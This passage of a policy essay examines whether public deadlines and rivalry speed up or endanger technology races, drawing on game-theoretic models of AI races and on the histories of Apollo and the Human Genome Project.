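The information row is based on averages over many possible races. For two teams with maximum enmity, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a zero chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 percent if everyone knows every team's. Public knowledge is dangerous because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.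 With five teams and full public knowledge, the chance is about 67 percent. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private.

The model leaves out the possibility that enmity exceeds 1, meaning that a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could come to accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI. By contrast, they say, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the acceptable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

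### Rivalry without speeches

The opposing view is that rivals already have reasons to compete before anyone announces a goal. Hornig's panel wrote of a space race months before Kennedy set his deadline. The pressure on AI companies doesn't come only from national goals either. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would probably favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Rumors can be enough to set off a response. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

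If rivals are going to compete anyway, secrecy may be worse than openness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology, and each advance raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would like to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and follow. If each finds out only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind in the meantime, and both may continue until the disaster happens.

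Faster news doesn't always help, because it gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Still, a public goal with a checkable result at least lets a rival see when a government has given up on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which would make these problems worse.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains when openness helps and when it hurts. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins, but Emery-Xu and his co-authors let luck play a part. They use *decisiveness*, written *m*, for how strongly performance determines victory. A state that leads in performance by a gap *g* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)). With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 55 percent of the time if *m*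 is 1 and 98 percent if *m* is 20. When *m* is very large, the leader's safety is again min(1, Δ/*e*).

In this model, public information leads states that discover a wide gap to compete less, and states that discover a narrow one to cut safety sharply. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners gains a state little, so the first effect is larger and openness is safer than secrecy. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, the second effect is larger and secrecy is safer. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, secrecy became safer at a decisiveness of about 6. Early research tends to be less decisive, because nobody yet knows which efforts will succeed.

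Emery-Xu and his co-authors use both effects to explain Cold War cases. Khrushchev's false boasts about Soviet missiles made the United States believe it was far behind, and Sputnik showed the two countries how close they were.

Their model suggests another danger in public deadlines. They treat officials' confidence about how soon a technology will arrive as a sign that officials think the race is decisive, and they warn that hype can raise risk needlessly. A public deadline expresses that confidence. A rival that believes the deadline may conclude that small gains will decide the outcome, and cut precautions at a stage when doing so gains it almost nothing.

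### When a lead ends the race

An announcement could also lead a rival to give up. Fudenberg and Koh trace this discouragement effect to economic models of patent races from the 1980s, in which firms watch each other's progress and one that falls behind may stop trying. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the prize is worth 100, a year's research costs 20, and a firm that works for a year has an even chance of finishing a stage. If both firms finish in the same year, a coin toss decides the winner. Two firms with one stage left each expect to gain about 23 by racing. A firm with two stages left, against a rival with one, wins only one time in six and expects to lose about 19, so it should quit. The leader can then slow down.

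Firms sometimes reveal their progress to discourage rivals. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists driving out risk-averse competitors among the reasons to do so, along with signaling strength and commitment. In Ding's model, news of a leader's progress can speed up a rival that still has a chance of catching up, but it discourages one that doesn't. So the same speech could intensify a race if the lead is small and end it if the lead is large.

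Raising the prize undermines the effect. In the example, the firm that is behind should stay in the race once the prize is worth more than about 213. A president who says the winner will dominate the world gives a rival that is behind a reason to keep going.

It is also unclear whether people who fall behind calmly withdraw, as the theory predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the faster, unsafe option. They also responded to how their opponent had just behaved. This is direct evidence against the prediction, though it comes from a simple game and not a contest between governments.

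Enmity probably determines whether a laggard responds to falling behind by taking more risk or less. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize Stafford's work as finding that a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A firm that quits loses a market but can invest elsewhere, while a state that fears for its independence has no such alternative and may turn to sabotage if it leaves the race.

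A public goal could also reduce enmity if rivals share it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects, and in 1963 Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon. In the trust dilemma, a joint announcement would make each side think the other is more likely to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest alone could lead countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence.

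Such agreements usually need inspection, and states resist inspections that would expose their other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier to monitor than most weapons, because it would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. That may stop being true if developers learn to train such systems on smaller or scattered machines.

### Leading as the safer course

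Some people accept that close races erode safety and conclude that their own side should get far ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring "a decisive military advantage" and thinks a dictatorship that got it first could impose its rule on everyone else. He therefore wants democracies, led by the United States, to win comfortably. He argues that a two-year lead would let them spend some of that time making the technology safe, while a two-month lead would force them to rush. In this view, the rival will build superintelligence anyway, so a country that held back would leave the most dangerous decisions to someone less careful.

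The 2025 AI Action Plan argues that whichever country has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and collect most of the economic and military benefits. Supporters can reasonably say that a country has little influence over the rules for a technology that others build.

The formula min(1, Δ/*e*) supports part of this, since a leader with twice the advantage can maintain twice the safety, up to the maximum. Katzke and Futerman give an example that also shows why the argument is tempting. Suppose American officials think their own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, but that holding back would leave a 20 percent chance of China building one, which they consider just as bad. They will then go ahead.

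The weakness is that neither number is fixed. A race leaves less time for research on control, which raises the 10 percent. A verified agreement could lower the 20 percent, and an American declaration that the winner will rule could raise it.

Katzke and Futerman also doubt that a comfortable lead could last. If spies can steal the results, the lead disappears. If they can't, a rival that sees no way to catch up has more reason to attack. A rival confident of winning might not attack, but then the race is close, and there is no spare time for safety. Aschenbrenner's supporters could answer that a partial lead is still better than none. That seems right if the leader's words and actions don't affect the rival's speed, and much less so if they do.

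### What the arguments take for granted

All of these arguments make assumptions about how a rival responds to an announcement. Testing those assumptions requires an estimate of what the rival would have done without the announcement, and angry speeches in its capital don't count as a response. A lack of response doesn't prove that the announcement was harmless either, since the rival may not have had the money or the engineers to respond.

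In the race models, a team also goes faster by taking fewer precautions. This is built into the score *c* − *s*, but it isn't always true. Operation Warp Speed spent more money to save time and kept its large trials. If programs with public deadlines mostly speed up this way, a tighter race could cost more money without causing more accidents. So we also need to check whether managers working to a public date neglect safety, for instance by overruling engineers who ask for more time.

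## Apollo: the deadline that was met

Advocates and skeptics of deadlines both cite Apollo, but its managers left unusually full records of what they expected and when. At a few points, those records show that the deadline and the funding diverged.

### Choosing the date

Two months before his speech, Kennedy had no plan to land anyone on the Moon. In March 1961 NASA asked for 30 percent more than Eisenhower had proposed for the coming year. Kennedy approved an extra $114 million for rockets but put off any decision about the Apollo spacecraft, according to the historian John Logsdon in *Project Apollo*. On April 12 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, and a week later an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed at the Bay of Pigs.

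On April 20 Kennedy sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson a memo, reproduced in NASA's *Project Apollo*, asking whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a space laboratory, a trip around the Moon, an uncrewed landing, a crewed landing or some other dramatic project "in which we could win". Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket designers, told Johnson that the crewed landing, the hardest of these, offered the best odds. He said an existing Soviet rocket could probably launch a small laboratory that year, and could send one man around the Moon by 1962 or 1963 if the Soviets skipped some safety features. Landing a crew and bringing it home would take a rocket about ten times as powerful, which neither country was likely to have, so the Soviet lead would matter much less.

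Von Braun thought an all-out program could land a crew on the moon in 1967 or 1968. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, named a landing by 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project that the United States could win. James Webb, NASA's administrator, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, then spent a weekend with their staffs writing the formal recommendation, and Johnson passed it to Kennedy unchanged on May 8. They proposed lunar exploration before the end of the decade and justified it on grounds of national prestige, even where the scientific or military value was marginal. They conceded that the Soviets might get there first but argued that coming second was better than not going.

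NASA may have chosen its private target of 1967 for political as well as engineering reasons. American Spacecraft cites a 1994 interview with Robert Seamans, NASA's third-ranking official in 1961, as evidence that American leaders expected a spectacular Soviet space feat in 1967 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the communist revolution. The White House accepted a suggestion to promise a landing by the end of the decade instead, so that NASA would have time to deal with any problems.

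### What the money bought

In *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*, NASA's Hugh Dryden told Johnson that the plan drawn up under Eisenhower put a Moon landing after 1970 but before 1975, and that the whole space program would cost $22.3 billion over ten years. Aiming for 1967 would raise that to $33.7 billion, largely because NASA would be paying for the same program in a shorter time.

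Congress approved the first installment quickly and with little opposition. The table shows NASA's appropriations, combining Logsdon's figures with the agency's budget records. At the time, each fiscal year began on July 1 of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | NASA appropriation | Events during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | $1.0 billion | Kennedy announces the goal |
| 1962 | $1.8 billion | NASA starts hiring contractors |
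| 1963 | $3.7 billion | NASA settles the route to the Moon |
| 1964 | $5.1 billion | NASA changes how it will test the Saturn V |
| 1965 | $5.3 billion | Appropriations peak |
| 1966 | $5.2 billion | Spending peaks |
| 1967 | $5.0 billion | Apollo 1 fire |
| 1968 | $4.6 billion | First Saturn V flight |
| 1969 | $4.0 billion | First crew orbits the Moon |
| 1970 | $3.7 billion | First landing |

Spending peaked at about $5.9 billion in 1966, a year after appropriations peaked, because contractors' bills arrive after Congress approves the money. Under the Eisenhower-era plan, budgets would have leveled off at around $2.5 billion a year, according to a history hosted by The Black Vault. NASA's civil service staff almost doubled, from 17,500 in 1961 to 34,300 at the end of 1965, and its contractors' workforce grew from 57,000 to 376,700. Before adjusting for inflation, the ten appropriations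 in the table total about $39 billion, roughly a sixth more than Dryden's estimate for the fast program.

Funding rose sharply after the announcement, but that doesn't show that the announcement caused the increase. Gagarin's flight prompted both. Congress was demanding a response before Kennedy had chosen one, and he might well have got a huge space budget in May 1961 without naming a year.

In February 1961 a NASA working group estimated how soon the agency could land people on the Moon with enough money but no public deadline. The group, led by George Low, then in charge of human spaceflight at headquarters, reported that a landing needed no invention or breakthrough and could happen between 1968 and 1971. The actual landing, in July 1969, falls near the middle of that range. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the skeptics, since money and readiness would explain the whole result.

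I wouldn't take it quite at face value, though, because Low's group also expected the landing program to cost $7 billion.

That cost estimate was far too low. By 1963 NASA's reviewers expected to spend $24 billion by the first landing attempt. A group that misjudged the cost so badly had probably misjudged the schedule too, so a well-funded program without a deadline might have landed some years later than 1969.

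### The speed Kennedy declined to buy

In 1962 Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's human spaceflight office, wanted another $400 million for Apollo that year. Webb refused to ask Congress for it or to take it from other programs, and Holmes apparently went to Kennedy directly. Kennedy then asked Webb whether a landing in 1966 was possible.

Webb replied on October 29 in a letter that NASA has published. The existing plan aimed for a landing in late 1967. An extra $427 million in the current fiscal year could bring it forward by six months. Bringing it forward by a full year would take about $900 million more in that fiscal year and $800 million more in the next, and costs after that would be 10 to 15 percent higher. It would also require testing all the rocket's stages in parallel and developing alternative components side by side, on a schedule that left no room for a serious test failure.

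Webb put the chance of meeting any target set as far ahead as 1967 at no better than fifty-fifty, but called the odds of landing within the decade "excellent". He acknowledged that NASA had picked a difficult date and scheduled the work against it to make people hurry. This is close to what goal-setting theory recommends, but the date NASA used was an internal one, which it could move without breaking a public promise.

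Kennedy taped a Cabinet Room meeting on November 21 in which he, Webb and their advisers argued about priorities. He wanted Apollo to be NASA's top priority. Webb called it one of the top priorities and defended a broader effort to lead in space, partly because Apollo depended on work outside its own budget, such as robotic Moon probes. Kennedy answered that the spending made sense only as a way to beat the Soviets, because "I'm not that interested in space". Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* suggests that he mainly meant space science.

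Kennedy insisted on winning but did not fund the faster schedule. His budget director had advised him to keep to Webb's plan, and the public deadline made that easy because NASA expected to meet it without speeding up. A deadline with slack can keep a program from moving as fast as it could.

In NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, the historian Dwayne Day points out that the lunar module, the craft that landed on the Moon, was the last part of Apollo to be ready. Its designers had to solve basic technical problems, and Day doubts that more money at any point would have made it ready before the summer of 1969.

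### Choosing a route

NASA did not hire a company to build the lunar module until November 1962, almost eighteen months after Kennedy's speech, because it had not decided how to get to the Moon. It had three main options:

- **Direct ascent:** the giant Nova rocket would send one complete spacecraft to the lunar surface and back.
- **Earth-orbit rendezvous:** two or more smaller rockets would launch the parts, and the crew would join them in orbit around the Earth.
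- **Lunar-orbit rendezvous:** one rocket would send two joined spacecraft to orbit the Moon. A small lander would go down and come back up to the other craft, which would carry the crew home.

Lunar-orbit rendezvous saves weight because the fuel and heat shield for the trip home stay in lunar orbit, so the lander doesn't have to carry them down and back up. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley center, argued for it in a blunt letter to Seamans in November 1961, bypassing several layers of managers, when most of NASA preferred another method. In June 1962 von Braun chose Houbolt's method, surprising his own staff, who had spent the day presenting the case for Earth-orbit rendezvous. He said it offered the most confidence of success "within this decade".

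The deadline was therefore part of the argument but didn't settle it. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, objected that a single rocket left no spare weight if astronauts turned out to need more protection from radiation. He also wanted NASA to consider which method would be more useful to the military. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* describes another critic, a Caltech engineer named Lees. He asked which method gave the best chance of landing by 1970 and recommended Earth-orbit rendezvous. Lees was a paid consultant to a company that disliked lunar-orbit rendezvous, but his case shows that people could accept the deadline and still disagree about how to meet it.

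In its final review, NASA preferred lunar-orbit rendezvous for its simplicity and cost as well as its schedule, so it might have chosen this method without a deadline. The deadline more clearly affected when NASA settled the dispute. Webb told Kennedy that NASA could not delay the decision and stay on schedule, even though nobody could prove in advance that the choice was right. Without a deadline, the dispute, which had already reached the president, could have gone on much longer.

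### Testing the rocket all at once

The clearest evidence that the deadline changed the program comes from the autumn of 1963. George Mueller, who had replaced Holmes in September, asked two experienced NASA engineers outside Apollo, John Disher and Del Tischler, to check the schedule. They assumed that funding and staffing would stay within current limits and NASA would not change its technical approach. On September 28 they reported that the first landing attempt was likely in late 1971, and that a landing within the decade was unlikely "with acceptable risk". They had only about 50 percent confidence in the 1971 date.

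Disher and Tischler thought an extra $1.8 billion to $2.9 billion over three years might bring the landing forward by one to two years and even lower the total cost. But in November the Senate voted to cut $612 million from NASA's request, and Congress eventually gave the agency about $600 million less than Kennedy had asked for.

Mueller changed the testing instead. Von Braun's engineers tested rockets a stage at a time, first flying a live first stage under dummy upper stages and adding live stages on later flights. Each of those early flights used a version of the rocket that would never fly again, which Mueller called "dead-end" testing. On October 31 he told the NASA centers to fly the Saturn V with every stage live and a complete spacecraft on its first launch. He also dropped all crewed flights on the smaller Saturn I. To protect the new schedule, he had contractors deliver early enough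 for launches several months ahead of the official dates.

The method, known as all-up testing, saves time only if the early flights mostly work. When a stage-by-stage test fails, engineers lose one live stage and know roughly where to look for the fault, whereas a failed all-up test destroys the whole vehicle, perhaps before the upper stages have produced any data. Von Braun's staff were incredulous, but they had no decisive objection, and the end-of-1969 deadline was approaching. Von Braun agreed in November and asked for fallback plans.

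NASA had planned six uncrewed Saturn V flights but launched only two. The first, in November 1967, worked. Engines failed on the second, in April 1968, but NASA still put a crew on the third, which orbited the Moon that December. The editors who published Mueller's *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963) estimate that all-up testing saved at least several months. The saving may have been larger. NASA launched four Saturn Vs in 1969, and at that rate four extra test flights would have taken a year and pushed the landing into 1970. Von Braun later said that the landing could not have come as early as 1969 without all-up testing.

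Mueller might have done this anyway, since the Air Force had tested its Minuteman missiles the same way and he had worked on that program before joining NASA. But the people who disagreed with him gave way when both the money and the date were fixed, and they would have had little reason to do so if the program could have slipped to 1971. The deadline itself probably brought the landing forward by between a few months and two years, much less than the six years between the landing and the Hornig panel's estimate of 1975. Money and readiness can account for most of the remaining difference.

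### What the slack allowed

NASA landed on the Moon five months before the public deadline but about a year and a half after its internal target. It had allowed itself six years and seven months from Kennedy's speech and took eight years and two months, about a quarter longer. According to Day's analysis for NASA, the first landing had already slipped to late 1968 before the Apollo 1 fire of January 1967, which killed three astronauts and delayed the program by more than another year.

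If Kennedy had promised a landing by 1967, as NASA's own target would have allowed, the same program would have been remembered as a failure. It would also have missed its deadline during the Vietnam War, when Congress was looking for cuts. In December 1966 von Braun told a magazine that a landing in 1968 was possible. Webb sent him an annoyed memo saying that NASA had no financial margins left and that optimistic dates could damage the credibility of those fighting for its budget. The two spare years thus helped NASA a good deal politically, but they also make its planning look better than it was.

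### Support that faded before the landing

The deadline protected Apollo's budget less firmly than its success suggests. On April 11, 1963, Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, urged Webb to have the dates removed from the Moon plan. He believed Kennedy could do this without an embarrassing reversal. If he was right, dropping the promise would have done Kennedy little political damage.

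Kennedy had doubts of his own. In a September 1963 recording described by the National Coalition for History, he told Webb that he saw little political benefit in the space program and asked whether the landing would come after his second term. In R&D World's *New tape*, he calls it "a political struggle now" and says they have to hold on to it. That autumn his budget office drafted a review of whether to back off from the landing goal. The draft concluded that, unless circumstances changed, only an overriding need to save money would justify doing so.

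Kennedy's assassination on November 22 ended that discussion. Logsdon writes that Apollo became in a sense a memorial to him, and Johnson would not abandon it. This makes Apollo a poor test of whether a promise binds a leader's successors, because few inherit one in such circumstances.

Even so, funding began to fall well before the landing. Some of the decline was natural, since a program spends most heavily while it is building factories and designing hardware. But Johnson also had a war and his domestic programs to pay for, and he would not fund a large successor to Apollo. In August 1968, almost a year before the first Moon landing, Webb began to shut down production of the Saturn V. The workforce fell from about 400,000 to under 150,000 by the early 1970s, according to History News Network's *Apollo*. When a program has a deadline, budget officials as well as supporters know when it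 is due to finish.

In *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon* (2010), Logsdon concluded that Apollo is a poor model for other national projects because its circumstances are unlikely to recur. Every success has its own circumstances, but much of what helped Apollo either existed before Kennedy named a date or had nothing to do with it: a rival who seemed to be winning, a goal NASA had picked in 1959, engineering that needed no breakthrough, and the death of the president who made the promise. Two later presidents gave similar speeches without most of these conditions.

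### The goals of 1989 and 2004

On July 20, 1989, the twentieth anniversary of the landing, President George H. W. Bush proposed returning to the Moon to stay and then going on to Mars. He gave no date until May 1990, when he said Americans should reach Mars by the fiftieth anniversary, in 2019. That was 29 years away, too distant to bind anyone then in office. Thor Hogan's *Mars Wars* (2007), a history published by NASA, recounts how estimates of around $500 billion over three decades turned Congress against the plan. Congress gave it almost no money, and it was dead by the mid-1990s.

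In January 2004, President George W. Bush set a nearer date, calling for a return to the Moon by 2020. He asked Congress for about $1 billion in new money over five years and told NASA to move another $11 billion from its existing programs. The new money was roughly 1 percent of NASA's five-year budget of about $86 billion, whereas the agency's budget rose 89 percent in the first year after Kennedy's speech.

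NASA designed new rockets and a new capsule for the Moon landing planned for 2020 under a program called Constellation. In 2009 a committee led by Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, reviewed the program in *Seeking a Human Spaceflight Program Worthy of a Great Nation*. The committee found that, on the planned budget, NASA could not afford to develop the lander and surface equipment until well into the 2030s, if ever. President Obama proposed canceling Constellation in 2010.

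The date did not bring in the money that advocates of deadlines would have hoped for, and it did not lead NASA to find a cheaper way to land on time. Neither President Bush faced a rival like the Soviet Union, as advocates can point out, but this means that Kennedy's budget depended on the rival at least as much as on the date.

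## The Human Genome Project and its rival

Apollo already had a rival when its deadline was set. The Human Genome Project had a public deadline from 1990 but no rival until 1998, so its records show how a program ran with a deadline alone and then with both. The project also tracked its costs and its laboratories' capacity.

### A distant date and nearer targets

Sequencing means reading the order of the chemical letters, or bases, in DNA. The human genome has about 3 billion of them. The 1990 plan allowed 15 years at about $200 million a year, but no affordable method existed yet. NIH and the Department of Energy put the cost of finished sequence at $2 to $5 a base, or $6 billion to $15 billion for the genome, at least twice the project's entire budget. In the most advanced laboratories, one person with one machine could finish about 2,000 bases a day and would have needed 1.5 million working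 days to sequence a single genome.

The planners therefore used the date to set a cost target. They would not sequence anything as large as a whole human chromosome until the cost fell below 50 cents a base, which would bring the genome down to $1.5 billion. In the meantime, laboratories would map the chromosomes by placing markers along them and practice sequencing on smaller genomes, such as those of bacteria and yeast.

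The first five-year plan aimed for a cost of 50 cents a base and for sequencing 10 million bases of human DNA by 1995. *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins and Galas, 1993) replaced it after three years and set a target of 50 million bases a year by 1998, counting all organisms. The target in the third plan was 500 million a year by 2003, at no more than 25 cents a base. These rates had to be reached only by the end of each period, but they let managers see long before 2005 whether they were on course.

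The date was less useful for raising money. Collins and Galas reported a budget of $170.6 million for 1993 against an estimated need of $218.9 million. They wanted another $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone, to keep the 2005 date achievable. The project's total budget did not grow by that much until 1998.

Even with its deadline, the project passed up chances to go faster. In 1994 the biologist Craig Venter's nonprofit institute proposed a faster way to sequence a bacterium, but NIH refused to fund it because reviewers thought it would not work. Venter's team finished the bacterium the next year anyway. *Managing "Big Science"* (Lambright, 2002) describes how two leading sequencers, Robert Waterston and John Sulston, then urged Francis Collins, the project's director, to start on the human genome at full speed and accept slightly lower accuracy. Collins already feared that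 the project was falling behind, but he chose to fund pilot studies first.

Those pilots went roughly to plan. In April 1996 NIH expected its six centers to sequence about 3 percent of human DNA in two years, according to BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996). By May 1998 laboratories around the world had sequenced about 3 percent. "This is where we expected to be at this point," a scientist on the public project told The Independent that month.

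### Celera enters

He was answering questions about Venter, who had just announced a company to sequence the genome by 2001, four years ahead of the public project. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Perkin-Elmer, Dr. Craig Venter, and TIGR Announce Formation of New Genomics Company* (1998) promises only to "substantially complete" the work in three years. The company, soon named Celera, expected to spend about $300 million.

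The wish to compete came before the public deadline. In the late 1980s, before the 1990 plan existed, the Nobel laureate Walter Gilbert tried to start a private genome company but could not raise the money. Venter succeeded because Perkin-Elmer's Applied Biosystems division had a much faster sequencing machine, and because he could use data and methods that taxpayers had already paid for.

Sequencing machines could read only a few hundred bases at a time, so every laboratory broke DNA into overlapping fragments and used computers to put them back in order. The public project first mapped larger pieces to their places on the chromosomes, then broke up and reassembled each piece separately. Celera planned to save years of mapping by breaking up the whole genome at once, a method called "whole-genome shotgun." But long stretches of human DNA recur almost identically in many places, which makes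 it hard for a computer to identify which copy a fragment came from.

Within three days the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that paid for Sulston's laboratory, promised to double its support to $330 million. Collins stopped the mapping and moved money to a few large centers, five of which would do 85 percent of the sequencing. He held a conference call with their directors every Friday. Waterston's laboratory ran 19 hours a day. The project also announced earlier dates and a new intermediate goal, a "working draft" covering at least 90 percent of the genome.

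| Announced | Working draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | None planned | 2005 |
| September 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| Actual | June 2000 | April 2003 |

By early 2000 the rivalry had become embarrassing. President Clinton told his science adviser to make the two sides work together, and Ari Patrinos, who ran the Energy Department's part of the project, negotiated a truce. On June 26 Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that both sides had a draft. Neither side had a finished genome, and Lambright notes that everyone involved understood the finish line was artificial.

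### The date, the rival or the machines

Project leaders gave the rival little credit. In September 1998 they attributed the new 2003 date to better technology, the pilot studies and foreign partners, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Human Genome Project 5-Year Research Goals 1998-2003*. Six months later they brought the draft forward and cited efficiency, but some researchers thought the race was responsible, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule*. Because they were defending a public program, officials had an obvious reason not to credit Venter.

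The effects of competition from Celera and of better machines are hard to separate because both came from the same company. Applied Biosystems finished its new machine in January 1998 and thought it was fast enough to guarantee that the public project would meet its 2005 date. It then sold the machine to both Celera and the public laboratories. Tony White, who ran the parent company, said that "we set off an arms race and we were in the arms business".

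The cost and output figures help somewhat.

| | 1990 | October 1998 | November 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a finished base | $2 to $5 | About 50 cents | Under 9 cents |
| Bases the project could finish in a year | Not recorded | 90 million | Over 1.4 billion |

Sequencing costs fell by 15 to 24 percent a year before October 1998 and by about a third a year afterward. Better machines, rather than the race, probably explain most of the fall, because it continued after the race was over. November (2018), in *More than Moore's Mores*, cites official estimates that sequencing a human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and about $10 million in 2007, a fall of about a third a year. By 2015 it cost just over $2,000. Manufacturers still competed to sell machines in those years, but nobody was racing to be first with the human genome.

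Celera probably had more effect on how soon the laboratories bought the machines and how hard they ran them. At the October 1998 rate, the rest of the genome would have taken 31 years, so the finish date depended on how quickly output grew. Scientists had sequenced slightly more than 5 million bases of human DNA in 1990, about 90 million by May 1998 and 180 million by September. If the total had kept growing at its average rate since 1990, it would have reached 3 billion in about 2005 based on the September figure, or 2008 based on the May figure. The project finished in 2003, so it may have gained two to five years over that trend. The true gain was probably smaller, because large-scale human sequencing began only in 1996 and output was already speeding up when Celera appeared.

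Congress did not sharply increase the project's funding in response to the rival. According to the budget table in Lambright, American funding grew by about 12 percent a year in the four years up to 1998 and by about 9 percent a year in the next four. Only the Wellcome Trust's contribution jumped. The biggest change was in how Collins spent the money. He had discussed closer coordination with his center directors in December 1997, and Lambright thinks that Venter pushed him into a decision he was already approaching.

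The retrospective *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the work would have taken many more years without the new machines and would probably have finished later without Celera. That seems about right. The machines made a 2003 finish possible, and competition from Celera perhaps brought the finish forward by a year or two by forcing a reorganization that might otherwise have dragged on. The 2005 target date by itself did the least to speed the project, though the cost targets that came with it pushed the laboratories toward cheaper methods before they had a competitor.

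### What counted as finished

The draft of June 2000 was much easier to produce than the sequence the project had promised. It covered 90 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome, and only 28 percent of that was in finished form. NHGRI later counted about 150,000 gaps in it. A typical base was in an unbroken stretch of 81,900 bases, compared with 27 million in the 2003 version. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2000) reported that the draft was 99.9 percent accurate, which is ten times the error rate allowed by the standard for finished sequence.

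Clinton nevertheless presented the draft as "the first survey of the entire human genome", and many listeners must have thought the job was done. The draft would have been a clear case of a narrowed goal if the project had stopped there, but its leaders had announced it from the start as an interim step, and they spent the next three years correcting errors and closing gaps.

The project narrowed its goal at the end. In September 1998 it promised a "complete, highly accurate" sequence (National Human Genome Research Institute, *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome*, 1998). By April 2003 its table of results listed only the working target of 95 percent of the gene-containing part. The change was not deceptive, because the 1998 planners had allowed for gaps that no existing method could close, as long as laboratories recorded their size and position.

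Most of the missing DNA was highly repetitive. It included much of the centromeres, the regions that cells grip to pull chromosomes apart when they divide. Nurk and colleagues completed these stretches in 2022 with machines that read far longer fragments, and other researchers finished the Y chromosome in 2023. The newly filled regions seemed to hold only 99 of the genome's roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. Greater urgency could not have closed the gaps in 2003, because the long-read machines did not exist yet.

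### What the race cost and gained

Researchers got a usable draft about eighteen months earlier than the public project had planned in 1998, which helped those looking for disease genes. The public draft was also cheap. Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated that it cost about $250 million worldwide, close to what Celera expected to spend. The project's $3 billion, which newspapers often contrasted with Celera's $300 million, also paid for 15 years of mapping, other genomes, new technology and research on ethics.

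The dispute over strategy ended without a clear winner. In 1999 Celera sequenced the fruit fly in four months, which showed that the shotgun method could handle a fairly complex animal. But for the human genome, the company combined its own fragments with the public project's data, so its result was not an independent test of the method. In *Shotgun Sequence Assembly and Recent Segmental Duplications Within the Human Genome* (2004), Xinwei She and colleagues compared a shotgun version of the genome with the public one. They found that the shotgun method handled long, nearly identical repeats badly and lost some of the genes inside them. They recommended the shotgun method for most of a genome and the slower method for the repeats.

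Competition in other fields has lowered the quality of published research, but here any damage to the public sequence was temporary. The laboratories kept their standard for the finished version, no more than one error in 10,000 bases, and met it. The race did change who could take part, as smaller centers lost money and influence to the five large ones. The biologist Sydney Brenner complained that the project had become "a bit like Stalinist Russia".

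The most lasting dispute was over who could use the data. In February 1996, at a meeting in Bermuda, the leaders of the public project agreed to release new sequence within 24 hours. An earlier rule had let researchers keep data private for six months. Once Celera appeared, the Bermuda rule gave it free daily access to the public project's data, while Celera withheld its own. Collins disliked racing on those terms, but the rule also limited what Celera could sell, because nobody would pay for sequence that was already public. Talks on merging the two efforts collapsed because Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights to the combined data for up to five years, and Collins would accept no more than one.

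The economist Heidi Williams measured the effect of such restrictions in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). Celera had sequenced some genes before the public project did, and companies had to negotiate a license to use those data commercially. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, within two years. Williams found 20 to 30 percent less later research and product development on these genes than on genes that had been public from the beginning. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended, perhaps because researchers had already chosen other genes to study.

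The license terms may have mattered more than ownership itself. Bhaven Sampat and Williams later found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019) that gene patents had, on average, little effect on subsequent research. Williams's estimate for Celera also assumes that its genes would otherwise have become public on the same date. If some would have been sequenced a year or two later without Celera, the company's net effect on research was less harmful than she estimated, and could even have been positive.

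## Fusion, cancer and other missed dates

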